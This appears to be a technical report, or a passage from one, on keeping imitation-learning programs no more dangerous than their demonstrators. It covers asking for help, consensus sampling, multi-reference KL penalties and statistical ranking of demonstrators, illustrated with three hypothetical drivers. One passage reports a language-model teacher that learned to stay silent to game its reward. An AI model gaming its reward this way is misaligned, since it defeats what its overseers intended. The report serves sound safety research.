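If the true policy is in the set, the program's own probability of taking an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. With probability θ, the program asks the demonstrator to act instead. The total probability of any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted.

This factor can be exact. When only Ana's and Ben's policies remain in the set, θ is 10% and the program, counting Ana's answers, takes the detour 44% of the time instead of Ana's 40%. The factors multiply from one step to the next, so an event that requires a detour in each of 50 such states becomes 117 times as likely, although it was extremely unlikely to begin with.

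To get a bound for any event, Cohen and colleagues combine this factor with a limit on how much the program asks. Let p be the probability that the event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let P be the probability that it happens when the program acts and the true policy stays in the set. Then

P ≤ p × exp( (t²S / P)^(1/3) ), where S = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Solving for P gives a bound of roughly t²S / (log(t²S / 27p))³ when p is very small. The bound holds for every event at once, so nobody has to specify which events are bad. It requires that the world respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it.

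The bound is much less impressive with numbers filled in. In the three-action example, S is about 2 billion, so over 1,000 steps the bound is below 100% only for events with p smaller than about 10⁻⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. In practice, the guarantee is useful for things the demonstrator would never do, because P is zero when p is exactly zero.

The limit on questions is just as loose. Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most S, so the program asks less and less often. But for the travel agent, S is about 10⁵⁰ if all policies start with equal weight, so the theorem doesn't explain the 487 questions in the experiment.

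Mixed records raise a more serious problem, because the set represents uncertainty about what a single demonstrator does. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy take turns answering in proportion to their shares. The program then imitates their pooled policy, which rushes 10.8% of the time in this state if they all visit it equally often. The first rush permanently eliminates Ana's policy from the set, and further answers only strengthen the evidence for the 10.8% rate. The theorem still holds, but p now includes everything Cy does.

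If the records include names, the designer can instead estimate one policy per person and take the minimum over people. The program then never rushes on its own, but it asks half the time no matter how much data it has, because the three people differ. The outcome also depends on who answers. If Cy does, the program and Cy together rush 25% of the time, which is worse than copying one of the three at random.

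### Consensus sampling

Taking the minimum over people gives each of them a veto. If Cy always rushed, the three would have no action in common and the program would ask every time. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a less fragile rule. The designer has k sources and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The intended sources are text and image generators, but the method works for any source that can produce an output and report its probability, including an estimated policy.

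The algorithm has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k sources at random and draw an action from it.
2. Look up the probability that every source gives to this action. Divide the average of the s smallest by the average of all k, and accept the action with that probability.
3. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

With s = 2, the two smallest probabilities of rushing are 0% and 2%, which average 1%, while the average over all three people is 17.3%. The program therefore accepts only 5.8% of its proposals to rush, compared with 86% of its proposals to go slowly. With R = 3, it rushes 1.4% of the time and abstains 2.4% of the time.

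The proof starts with a single round, in which the program proposes action a with probability equal to the average of the k sources' probabilities for a. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels this average and leaves g(a), the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. Over R rounds, the program therefore takes action a with probability at most R·g(a).

Now choose any set U of harmful actions, and find the s sources least likely to produce something in U. For each action, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over these s sources. Adding up over U gives

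P(action in U) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest sources)

In the example the bound is 3 × 1%, or 3%, and the true figure is 1.4%. The program doesn't need U as an input, and the designer can choose U afterwards.

The chance that a round ends in acceptance is the sum of g(a) over all actions, which the paper calls Z. The program abstains if none of its R rounds ends in acceptance, which has probability (1 − Z)^R. Here Z is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.71, so with three rounds the probability of abstaining is 0.29³, or about 2.4%.

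Adding rounds barely increases the risk in this case. A program that kept trying until it accepted something would still rush only 1.41% of the time, since its risk can't exceed 1/Z times the average of the s safest. R matters when the sources have little in common. With Z at 1%, a program that never abstained could cause harm up to 100 times as often as that average. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other rule can abstain less often without allowing a larger multiple in the worst case.

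A low abstention rate requires more than half of the sources to be safe and to overlap. The overlap of two people is the smaller of their two probabilities for each action, summed over all actions, which is 90% for Ana and Ben. With three sources and s = 2, the program abstains with probability at most (1 − overlap/2)^R, which is 17% here, whatever Cy does. If Cy always rushed, the program would rush 1.8% of the time and abstain 16% of the time, while a program that copied someone at random would rush 34% of the time.

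The method fails when the designer is wrong about s. If Ben behaved exactly like Cy, only Ana would be safe, and with s = 2 the program would rush 33% of the time. Setting s = 1 protects against this, but it lets any one source force the program to abstain. With a single round, s = 1 is the same as the minimum rule.

Kalai and colleagues' experiments are small. In the first, three sources produced 64-bit strings. One source was uniformly random, another was slightly biased towards ones, and the third always set certain bits to a fixed pattern that counted as unsafe. Consensus sampling suppressed long patterns much more than short ones. It can do little about a one-bit pattern, because the safe sources also produce it about half the time. For a 16-bit pattern, the formula gives an abstention rate of about 56% with one round and 6% with five.

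In the second experiment, two of three image sources were the same ordinary model, and every image from the third counted as unsafe. Over 30 prompts, the program never returned an unsafe image, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources overlapped completely and the unsafe source gave all its probability to its own images, which made them simple to reject. With only 30 prompts, the true unsafe rate could be as high as 12%.

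### Penalising distance from several references

Developers who fine-tune language models commonly maximise a learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / b(a) )

where π is the new policy and b the reference. It is infinite if π ever does something that b never does. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) works out what happens with several references, each with a weight c, where the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum of the penalties is

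Σ π(a) log( π(a) / ∏ bᵢ(a)^cᵢ )

Apart from a constant, this is the penalty for a single reference, the geometric pool, whose probabilities are proportional to ∏ bᵢ(a)^cᵢ. To get the fine-tuned policy, multiply each of the pool's probabilities by exp(γ × reward) and rescale them to sum to 1. A larger γ means a weaker penalty.

If any reference gives an action zero probability, the product is zero too, so one zero is enough to rule out the action, as under the minimum rule. But if the designer penalises KL(b‖π) instead, the paper shows that the combined reference is the ordinary weighted average, and a single zero no longer rules out the action.

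The next table compares the rules, with equal weights for the three people.

| Rule | Slow | Detour | Rush | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 47% | 36% | 17% | 0% |
| Minimum | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Consensus, s = 2, R = 3 | 55.0% | 41.2% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Geometric pool | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0% |

The geometric pool looks like the best of the four if Ana's probability of rushing is exactly zero, because it then neither rushes nor abstains. But even if Ana visited the state 400 times without rushing, a true rate of 0.75% would still be plausible. At that rate, the geometric pool would rush 5% of the time, more often than either Ana or Ben. Consensus sampling would rush 1.9% of the time, and the minimum rule 0.75%.

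Fine-tuning makes this worse. If the reward multiplies the weight of rushing by 20 relative to the other actions, the probability of rushing rises from 5% to 52%. The paper's guarantees concern how much reward the policy loses because the reward model is imperfect, and they do not limit harm.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found the same weakness with a single reference. A model trained to imitate people gives some probability to things they would never do, because its data can't rule them out. An optimiser can then favour those things. With a total penalty of 10 allowed, it can raise the probability of a behaviour from one in 22,000 under the reference to a certainty.

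They tested this with a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum, so the teacher learned to say nothing. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations in 85% of comparisons when the allowed penalty was 10, and in 89% when it was 20.

The remedy is to measure distance from the minimum-probability imitator. As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the kept policies, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given distance of the imitator is therefore within the same distance of the demonstrator. If the kept policies have no action in common, every policy is infinitely far from the imitator, so the optimiser must be free to abstain.

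Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. The 2024 paper calls an ensemble of models a possible step, but expresses reluctance to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the plausible policies. An ensemble of Ana, Ben and Cy would cover three people, and if all three shared a bad habit, none would veto it.

### What abstaining costs

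Kalai and colleagues define abstention as safe. That is reasonable for a program that writes text, but a car keeps moving when its program declines to act, so abstaining can cause harm. Suppose that only rushing and abstaining can cause harm in the three-action example. The minimum rule is then safer than consensus sampling only if abstaining is less than 1/35 as dangerous as rushing. If abstaining is more than 35% as dangerous, the minimum rule causes more harm than copying one of the three demonstrators at random. Consensus sampling causes less harm than random copying as long as abstaining is less than 6.5 times as dangerous as rushing.

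Abstentions may also come when there is little time to wait for an answer, because the program requests help where demonstrators disagree, and cautious and bold drivers probably disagree most in urgent situations. The 2022 event bound assumes that the demonstrator's action arrives immediately.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention from consensus sampling. After R rejections, its method returns one of the rejected candidates. It shortlists those with the highest acceptance probabilities and picks the one to which the k − s most favourable sources give the most probability. In the three-action example, this fallback picks rushing 38% of the time, because most of the rejected candidates are rushes and because Cy's 50% for rushing is higher than Ben's 48% for the detour. The overall rate of rushing rises from 1.4% to 2.3%.

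The fallback adds (1 − Z)^R times its own risk to the bound. The paper treats this term as negligible, but it is negligible only if the sources overlap enough. With Z at 1% and R at ten rounds, the fallback would make 90% of the decisions.

In the paper's simulations with hostile sources, ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 72–83% of cases. The new method never abstained, and safe models supplied its answer in 68–83% of cases, compared with 1–20% for the ordinary method. But that comparison counts abstentions as failures, and unsafe models also supplied the answer more often, in 17–32% of cases instead of 8–16%. The new method is an improvement only where having no answer is about as bad as having an unsafe one.

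Even when waiting is harmless, questions take up someone's time. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot explores difficult terrain under a remote operator. Continuous or badly timed interventions add to the operator's workload without improving performance, so the robot learns to predict when help will be useful. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), the program receives a fixed penalty for each request, which the designer sets to keep the number of requests within a budget.

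Rationing questions this way is sensible, but the event bound no longer holds, because a program that estimates little benefit from an answer will sometimes act where the minimum rule would have required it to ask.

### Many decisions in a row

A small risk per decision adds up over an episode. Suppose an episode contains 50 states like the one in the example, and someone who never rushes takes over whenever the program abstains. Under the minimum rule, the program never rushes, but it abstains 25 times per episode. With consensus sampling, it rushes at least once in half of all episodes and abstains at least once in 71% of them. Adding up the bound of 3% per state gives 150%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

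The designer could instead apply consensus sampling to the sequence of 50 actions as a single output, so that one bound covers the episode. But demonstrators overlap less on long sequences than on single actions. Ana and Ben overlap by 90% in one state and by about 28% over 50 states. With s = 2 and R = 3, the program would abstain in about 64% of episodes.

The program would rush in fewer than one episode in 50,000. Over 50 states, Ben rushes about once and Cy about 25 times, so hardly any sequence with a rush is likely under both. The minimum rule would produce a sequence less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Either way, the program would have to commit to all 50 actions in advance, which a driver can't do.

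Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long outputs. They expect better results on narrow tasks such as yes-or-no decisions and suggest training models to stay close to a common standard.

Another way to control the total is to ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that can make mistakes it can't recover from. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so a low average risk per step isn't enough.

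Before taking an action, Plaut and colleagues' program checks whether a human mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar state. If not, it asks the mentor. They proved that over T steps, the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the fraction of steps with a question both shrink to zero as T grows. The proof assumes that the mentor's choice in one state is almost as safe in a similar one and that the program can measure similarity perfectly.

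The number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of measurements that describe a state. When T is a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions with one measurement and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that a mentor may not always be available. They suggest that starting from existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions, but leave this to future work.

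## Estimating from records who is best or safest

A designer can't promise that a program will be no more dangerous than the safest demonstrator without knowing who that is. Even consensus sampling requires a guess at how many sources are safe. This report has so far treated the harm rates of Ana, Ben and Cy as exact, but each rate is estimated from a small number of harmful episodes.

| Demonstrator | Harmful episodes | Recorded harm rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
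|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 0.06–1.8% |
| Ben | 4 of 400 | 1.0% | 0.3–2.5% |
| Cy | 16 of 200 | 8.0% | 4.6–12.7% |

Ana's upper limit is the true rate at which only 2.5% of 400-episode samples would contain two harms or fewer. Her interval and Ben's overlap too much for us to tell from the records which of them is safer. If they were equally dangerous, there would still be a 69% chance of six harms splitting at least as unevenly as two to four. Cy is clearly more dangerous than either.

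The usual formula for the number of episodes needed from each of two people with harm rates p₁ and p₂ is

n = ( 1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,700 episodes each, nearly twelve times what Ana and Ben recorded. Telling Ben's 1% from Cy's 8% takes only about 140. If Ana's and Ben's rates were ten times lower, the number would rise to about 47,000.

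Surgeons' death rates have the same problem. The National Health Service in England began publishing them for individual surgeons in June 2013, and Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how likely the figures were to reveal a surgeon with a high death rate. The median colon cancer surgeon had 55 cases, and 3% of patients died within 90 days. With that many cases, a surgeon with three times that death rate had only a 20% chance of standing out. For thyroid surgery, where 0.08% of patients died in hospital, a whole career would probably be too short to reveal a surgeon with five times the average rate. Harrison and colleagues concluded that a normal record is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. They recommended judging individuals by more common outcomes and analysing rare ones mainly at the hospital level. For drivers, that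 could mean counting near misses, if near misses do correlate with harm.

### A demonstrator with no recorded harm

Suppose a fourth person, Dee, recorded 50 episodes without harm. A person with a true rate p gets through n episodes without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, so Dee's true rate could be as high as 6%. By the same one-sided standard, Ana's could be as high as 1.6%, so Dee's recorded rate of zero doesn't show that she is the safest. She would need about 600 harmless episodes to support the claim that her rate is below 0.5%.

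Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is, since 3/n depends only on how many patients the trial had. A clean record also depends on how well someone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. If Dee's log contains only the collisions she reported herself, 600 clean episodes would be weak evidence that she rarely collides.

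### Selection bias

The demonstrator with the highest recorded average is usually worse than the records suggest, because good luck helps people reach the top. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The top-ranked demonstrator's estimate is at least as high as the truly best demonstrator's, while their true value is no higher. The top-ranked demonstrator's error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best demonstrator's. If the estimates are unbiased, the best demonstrator's error is zero on average, so the top-ranked demonstrator's error is zero or more on average.

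Suppose three demonstrators all have a true average of 70, and each recorded average has a standard error of 4 points. The expected value of the highest recorded average is 73.4, because the expected overstatement for three equal candidates is 0.85 standard errors. With ten candidates, the expected overstatement is 1.54 standard errors, which raises the expected highest average to about 76.2.

The bias shrinks when the candidates' true values differ, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (2007) to the original paper on the optimizer's curse fixed a simulation error that had made the bias look less than half its actual size in some cases. With true values of 66, 70 and 74 and the same standard error, the corrected figures give an overstatement of 2.2 points. The designer picks the best candidate 73% of the time.

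The bias makes the demonstrator with the lowest recorded harm rate look too safe. If ten demonstrators each have a 1% chance of causing harm in any episode, and each has 400 recorded episodes, the lowest recorded rate will be about 0.32% on average. There is a 17% chance that at least one of the ten will have no recorded harm.

How much this matters depends on how the designer uses the winner. If the guarantee sets the winner's recorded return of 73.4 as a floor, a program that copied the winner perfectly would fall 3.4 points short. If the reference is instead the winner's policy, the guarantee can still hold, but the program may cause three times as much harm as expected from the records.

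In the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), uncorrected averages did best for choosing whom to follow. For predicting how the chosen candidate would perform, cross-fitting did best when the candidates were similar, and uncorrected averages did best when the differences were large.

The simplest remedy is to hold out data, and cross-fitting is one way to do this. The designer chooses the winner with half of each person's episodes and estimates the winner's value with the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Luck in one half doesn't affect the other. With a single split, the standard error rises from 4 points to 5.7, and Ana's 400 episodes become two sets of 200 with about one harm in each.

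Another remedy is to make the intervals wide enough that all of them are likely to be right at once. If each of three intervals has a 98.3% chance of being right, all three are right with a probability of at least 95%, so the winner's interval is right with at least that probability, whoever wins. With a standard error of 4, this widens each interval from ±7.8 points to ±9.6, or to ±11.2 with ten candidates. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, reduce this widening by concentrating on the candidates who might plausibly have won. When one candidate is far ahead, that candidate's interval is almost as narrow as an ordinary one.

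Shrinkage moves each person's estimate toward the group average, and moves it further when that person has fewer records. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that two papers published a year apart arrived at this remedy. Suppose past experience with similar demonstrators is worth 100 extra episodes with one harm. Adding these to each person's records gives Ana an estimated harm rate of (2 + 1)/(400 + 100), or 0.6%, and Dee a rate of (0 + 1)/(50 + 100), or 0.67%, so Ana now ranks as safer than Dee.

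The adjustment can be very large. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes an analysis of 2,724 physicians in Illinois in which the median reliability of individual outcome measures was 0.1. At that reliability, the adjustment moves an estimate nine-tenths of the way to the average.

Shrinkage needs a prior distribution, and Ben-Haim asks where that prior is supposed to come from. Shrinkage can also make a dangerous person look safer. With the same 100 extra episodes, it lowers Cy's estimated rate from 8% to 5.7%. A designer who wants to exclude dangerous demonstrators should probably use Cy's interval instead.

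### Easier cases

None of these remedies helps if the demonstrators faced different tasks. As *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* explains, a clinician who mostly treats patients with good prospects will have good results. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally safe, each causing harm on 0.25% of easy trips and 2.75% of hard ones. If 90% of Ana's trips are easy but only 70% of Ben's are, their overall rates are 0.5% and 1.0%, as in the records. More records of the same kind would only make Ana's false advantage look more certain. A harder mix of trips can't explain Cy's record, however. Even if all of Cy's trips had been hard, a driver as safe as Ana would have caused harm on only 2.75% of them, well below Cy's lower limit of 4.6%.

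Risk adjustment corrects for differences recorded in the log. In the method that *Direct risk standardisation* calls indirect, a person's score is their recorded harms divided by the number expected for their mix of cases at the group's average harm rates. Ana and Ben would both score 1. But these scores are a poor way to compare people. Suppose both drivers caused half the average harm on easy trips and twice the average on hard ones. They would still be equally safe on any given trip, but Ana would score 1.3 and Ben 1.7 because more of Ben's trips are hard.

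Applying each person's own rates to a common mix of trips avoids this. But Ana's rate on hard trips would be based on 40 episodes, and if she had no hard trips, the designer would have to guess the rate from a model. *Hospital Quality Risk Standardization via Approximate Balancing Weights* (2020) found that adjustment made little difference for most hospitals but a large difference for some small ones, and notes that its final correction step is essentially extrapolation. *Targeted Quality Measurement of Health Care Providers* (2021) recommends weighting methods that show the user when an adjustment goes beyond the data.

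Random assignment also balances the factors that nobody recorded. Someone who is still collecting demonstrations can assign trips by lot, and some existing records come close to this, such as those of bail judges who receive cases by rotation. *Do High-Cost Hospitals Deliver Better Care?* uses rotating dispatch, which sends ambulance companies to patients in the same area almost at random, and the company affects which hospital the patient goes to. In that study, common quality indicators, such as whether heart attack patients received "appropriate care", were generally not associated with better outcomes. Near-miss counts may also be a poor guide to which demonstrators are safest.

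Other measures passed the same kind of test. *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* found that patients whom ambulances took to higher-scoring hospitals did better, so ordinary records can contain information about quality. But the assignment of patients to hospitals may not be fully random, since some hospitals might influence ambulance crews to bring them wealthier patients, as The Incidental Economist's *Good quasi-randomness is hard to find* points out.

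Random assignment doesn't make harm more frequent, so it still takes about 4,700 episodes from each to tell Ana and Ben apart. Hull's *Estimating Hospital Quality with Quasi-experimental Data* (2018) therefore combines the ambulance approach with shrinkage. His method also allows a hospital to be better for some patients than for others. If the same is true of demonstrators, who is safest depends on which trips the program will make.

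### Inferring skill without scores

Some collections contain no returns or harms at all, only what each person did. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced a method called ILEED that estimates skill from such records, as long as they include the demonstrators' identities. It assumes that everyone follows the same optimal policy π*, mixed with random choices:

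P(a | s, demonstrator i) = ρ·π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|

Here ρ is the person's expertise in state s, from 0 (acting at random) to 1 (acting perfectly). ILEED computes ρ by comparing a list of numbers that describes the person's skills with another that describes what the state requires. It fits the policy and both lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

In one simulation, three demonstrators each mastered a different task and acted almost at random in the other two. The best of them earned 0.44, and ILEED's policy earned 0.70 by combining their strengths. Beliaev and colleagues also applied the method to human chess endgames, with players grouped by rating. From the lowest-rated group to the highest, the estimated expertise was 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.9328 and 0.9329, so the order was right but the top two groups were almost equal. On a task where people steered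 a robot arm to place a nut on a rod, ILEED succeeded 66% of the time on average over seven combinations of demonstrators, compared with 62% for the strongest method that did not use the demonstrators' identities. With the records of all six people, the two methods tied at 78%.

Even unlimited data may not identify the optimal policy. If every demonstrator chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20%, they may be experts whose optimal policy mixes the two, or they may be trying to follow a policy that always picks the first and making mistakes 20% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues proved that the data determine a unique optimal policy only under further conditions, including that the designer already knows which skills each state requires.

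People's mistakes also tend to follow a pattern. In the earlier example with three actions, Ana never rushes and Cy rushes half the time. If Ana's policy is optimal, ILEED can't describe Cy, because even someone choosing at random would rush only a third of the time.

### LEOS-IL

Pan and colleagues developed a method, LEOS-IL, that does not assume random mistakes. They describe each person's records as a mixture of one good behaviour and one bad behaviour:

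d_i(s,a) = α_i·d_good(s,a) + (1 − α_i)·d_bad(s,a)

The expertise α_i is the fraction of demonstrator i's recorded actions that come from the good behaviour. The bad behaviour can follow any pattern, but it is the same for all demonstrators.

A neural network learns to predict who recorded each action, without any labels of good or bad actions. Suppose two people recorded equally many actions, with expertise 0.9 and 0.1. A good action then comes from the first person 90% of the time, and a bad one 10% of the time. If the network predicts a 70% probability that the first person recorded some action, the chance that the action is good is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8, or 75%.

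This calculation requires each person's α, which is also unknown. LEOS-IL starts with random values between 0.1 and 0.9 and trains the network as if they were correct. It then sets each person's α to the fraction of their actions that the network classifies as more likely good than bad, and repeats the process. If the estimates end up nearly identical, it starts again with new random values.

The method can recover the true scores only under certain conditions:

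- At least two people must differ in expertise. Otherwise identity contains no information about quality.
- Some actions must certainly be good and others certainly bad. Without these, people with expertise of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would fit equally well as 0, 0.5 and 1, with the third person's entire behaviour counted as good.
- The theorem that guarantees correct scores takes the expertise levels as known. No proof shows that the alternating procedure finds them.

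Even then, swapping "good" and "bad" and replacing every α with 1 − α would fit the records equally well. LEOS-IL therefore has an expert check a few labels and reverses every label if most of those checked are wrong. Pan and colleagues used five checks and found that one worked about as well.

In a second stage, a program learns by trial and error, using the network's scores as its reward, and the network keeps learning from the program's attempts. This stage needs a simulator or an environment where mistakes are acceptable.

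The team tested LEOS-IL on four simulated robots, using 5,000 recorded actions from each of six demonstrators. The demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The next table compares the results with two possible references. The best demonstrator's value is a weighted average of the good and bad policies' scores.

| Expertise | Robot | Pooled records | Best demonstrator | LEOS-IL |
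|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.9 | Ant | 4,016 | 6,216 | 6,085 |
| 0.1–0.9 | HalfCheetah | 9,989 | 14,756 | 8,751 |
| 0.1–0.9 | Swimmer | 191 | 310 | 305 |
| 0.1–0.9 | Walker2d | 3,097 | 5,130 | 3,959 |
| 0.05–0.15 | Ant | 1,816 | 2,091 | 5,932 |
| 0.05–0.15 | HalfCheetah | 5,222 | 5,818 | 7,335 |
| 0.05–0.15 | Swimmer | 71 | 86 | 195 |
| 0.05–0.15 | Walker2d | 1,063 | 1,317 | 2,962 |

When the demonstrators had low expertise, LEOS-IL did much better than every one of them. When their expertise varied widely, it did worse than the best demonstrator on all four robots, and worse than the pool on HalfCheetah. It still scored at least twice as high as any other method that had to learn from the unsorted records, including ILEED. LEOS-IL was a large advance in imitation learning, but a guarantee to do no worse than the pool would have failed in one of eight cases.

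The expertise estimates were almost perfect in the first test, with average errors below 0.004. In the second test they were too high. On Walker2d, the true values ran from 0.05 to 0.15 and the estimates from 0.18 to 0.29. The order of the demonstrators was still right on every robot. After the first stage, between 21% and 57% of the actions that the network had labelled good were actually bad. The second stage corrected most of these errors, partly because the designers set the fraction of actions to treat as good to its true value, 10%. When they tried 20% on Ant, the return fell from 5,932 to 1,757.

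### Whether inferred skill measures safety

Pan and colleagues built every demonstrator's records from the same two policies, so their benchmark could not test the assumption that demonstrators share one good behaviour and one bad one. Any two demonstrators satisfy this assumption, since each can stand for one of the two behaviours. With three or more, a designer can check whether their action probabilities in each state lie on a straight line, as they must if everyone mixes the same two behaviours.

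Ana, Ben and Cy fail this check. Ana goes slowly 60% of the time, takes the detour 40% of the time and never rushes, while Cy's figures are 30%, 20% and 50%. Ben rushes 2% of the time, which would put him 4% of the way from Ana to Cy. He should then go slowly 59% of the time and take the detour 39% of the time, but his actual figures are 50% and 48%. Ben's preference for the detour is a difference in taste unrelated to how often he rushes, so a single number for expertise can't describe both.

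Even when two behaviours fit the records, the expert has to decide which one is good. An expert who judges by return may approve of rushing, which gives Cy the highest expertise, while one who judges by harm would give Ana the highest. That one answer can therefore reverse the whole ranking and change the choice of reference.

ILEED doesn't use an expert's judgments, so it has no information about harm. If most demonstrators share a dangerous habit, the policy that best explains their records will include the habit, and ILEED will rate a careful person who avoids it as unskilled. Neither method measures safety unless someone specifies what is safe.

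Skilled human drivers are not necessarily safe ones. Williams and O'Neill, in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, compared holders of national competition licences in three US states with other drivers of the same age and sex. In each state, the race drivers had more crashes and speeding violations per person. They also drove more, but according to Science Serving Society this does not explain all of the difference. A later review, *Literature on driver training, motor sport, and crashes on public roads*, found that motor sport was associated with risky driving, but that there were too few studies for reliable conclusions. The comparison shows that a designer can't use skill as a substitute for a count of harms, though it doesn't show that skill itself makes drivers dangerous, because racing probably attracts people who like speed.

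### From confidence limits to a candidate set

A designer who can't identify the safest demonstrator can keep everyone who might be the safest. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) describes a simple way to do this with confidence intervals that all hold at once. For three people, each interval needs 98.3% confidence, which gives 0.03–2.1% for Ana, 0.2–2.9% for Ben and 4.1–14% for Cy. The designer removes anyone whose lower limit is above someone else's upper limit, which leaves Ana and Ben. This candidate set has at least a 95% probability of containing the truly safest person, provided that case mix hasn't distorted the records.

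The program then has to be no more dangerous than either of the two. If it is, and the set contains the safest person, it is at least as safe as that person, even though nobody knows who that is.

The same procedure works for return. If the return of a single episode has a standard deviation of 30 points, the intervals are 60 ± 3.6 for Ana, 70 ± 3.6 for Ben and 90 ± 5.1 for Cy, so Cy is the only candidate for the best. Raising the confidence of all six intervals to 99.2%, so that the limits for return and harm hold together, doesn't change the candidates for best or safest.

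Comparing intervals is cautious and can keep people whom a sharper test would remove. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) instead tests each candidate directly and keeps those who could still have the lowest mean, allowing for ties. But its guarantee relies on large samples, so it may not hold when there are only two harms in 400 episodes.

Demonstrators with few records are hard to rule out as the safest. Dee's lower limit is zero, so she stays in the set of possible safest demonstrators no matter how few episodes she recorded. The program must then match someone whose policy is almost unknown. A designer can avoid this by requiring a minimum number of episodes, but has to set it before looking at anyone's harms, because a minimum chosen afterward can favor people who were just lucky.

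Looking for the most dangerous demonstrators is often more productive than looking for the safest. *csranks* (2024), a statistical software package, finds the set of candidates that could be the worst by reversing the signs of the estimates. Here that set contains only Cy. The designer can exclude Cy and pool the other two without deciding which of them is safer. Excluding Cy lowers the pool's return from 70 to 65 and its recorded harm rate from 2.2% to 0.75%.

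## Experiments on simulated mixed data

A designer who drops Cy from the records and trains a program on the rest can't tell from those records alone whether the program meets the guarantee. Researchers can check this in a simulator, because they build the demonstrators themselves, so they know the true policies, and can run the program often enough to measure its value. They can also repeatedly record fresh data and retrain to measure the δ in the guarantee, which is how often the program falls short of the reference.

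The main tests date from 2020 to 2023 and used small neural networks on simulated robots, mazes and games.

### Estimating the reference from the records

In 2020, Simão and colleagues tested how much performance SPIBB loses when it has to estimate its reference policy. Their random environments had 50 states and four actions, and the only reward was 1 for getting to the state that was hardest to reach. The reference policy's value was nine-tenths of the way from that of random behaviour to the best possible value. They drew between 10 and 2,000 episodes from this policy and repeated each setting 250,000 times.

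With very few episodes, the worst 1% of SPIBB's runs were about as bad as the worst 1% of plain copies of the reference. With around 100 episodes, SPIBB's worst 1% were about as good as when it was given the exact reference. Even at 1,000 episodes, the theorem gives no meaningful guarantee for an environment of this size.

On average, SPIBB did slightly better with the estimated reference than with the true one. Simão and colleagues attribute this surprising result to errors in the estimate. In some states the estimate happens to favour the best action, and in others it favours a bad one. The learner then steers towards the states where the error helped and avoids the others, so the errors don't cancel out.

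The helicopter task is harder because position and speed vary continuously, so no state recurs exactly. A flight earns up to 10 points, depending on how close the helicopter is to the top right corner when it leaves the permitted area, or −1 if it goes too fast. The team trained each method on 1,000 separate sets of records. The next table gives the results for Soft-SPIBB, the version with an error budget. The true reference policy has a value of 2.27.

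| Reference given to Soft-SPIBB | Recorded steps | Runs that beat the true reference | Average value | 1% of runs fell below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True policy | 3,000 | 99% | 2.99 | 2.31 |
| Neural-network copy | 3,000 | 76% | 2.48 | 1.71 |
| Copy from counts of nearby records | 3,000 | 79% | 2.66 | 1.51 |
| True policy | 10,000 | 100% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Neural-network copy | 10,000 | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
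| Copy from counts of nearby records | 10,000 | 98% | 3.45 | 2.09 |

The last column shows the guarantee each method could have met. With 3,000 steps and the neural-network copy, a designer who accepts δ = 1% needs a tolerance ζ of 0.56, a quarter of the reference's value. With 10,000 steps, ζ can be zero. The count-based copy has the higher average in both cases but needs a larger ζ, so a designer who chose by average would get the weaker guarantee.

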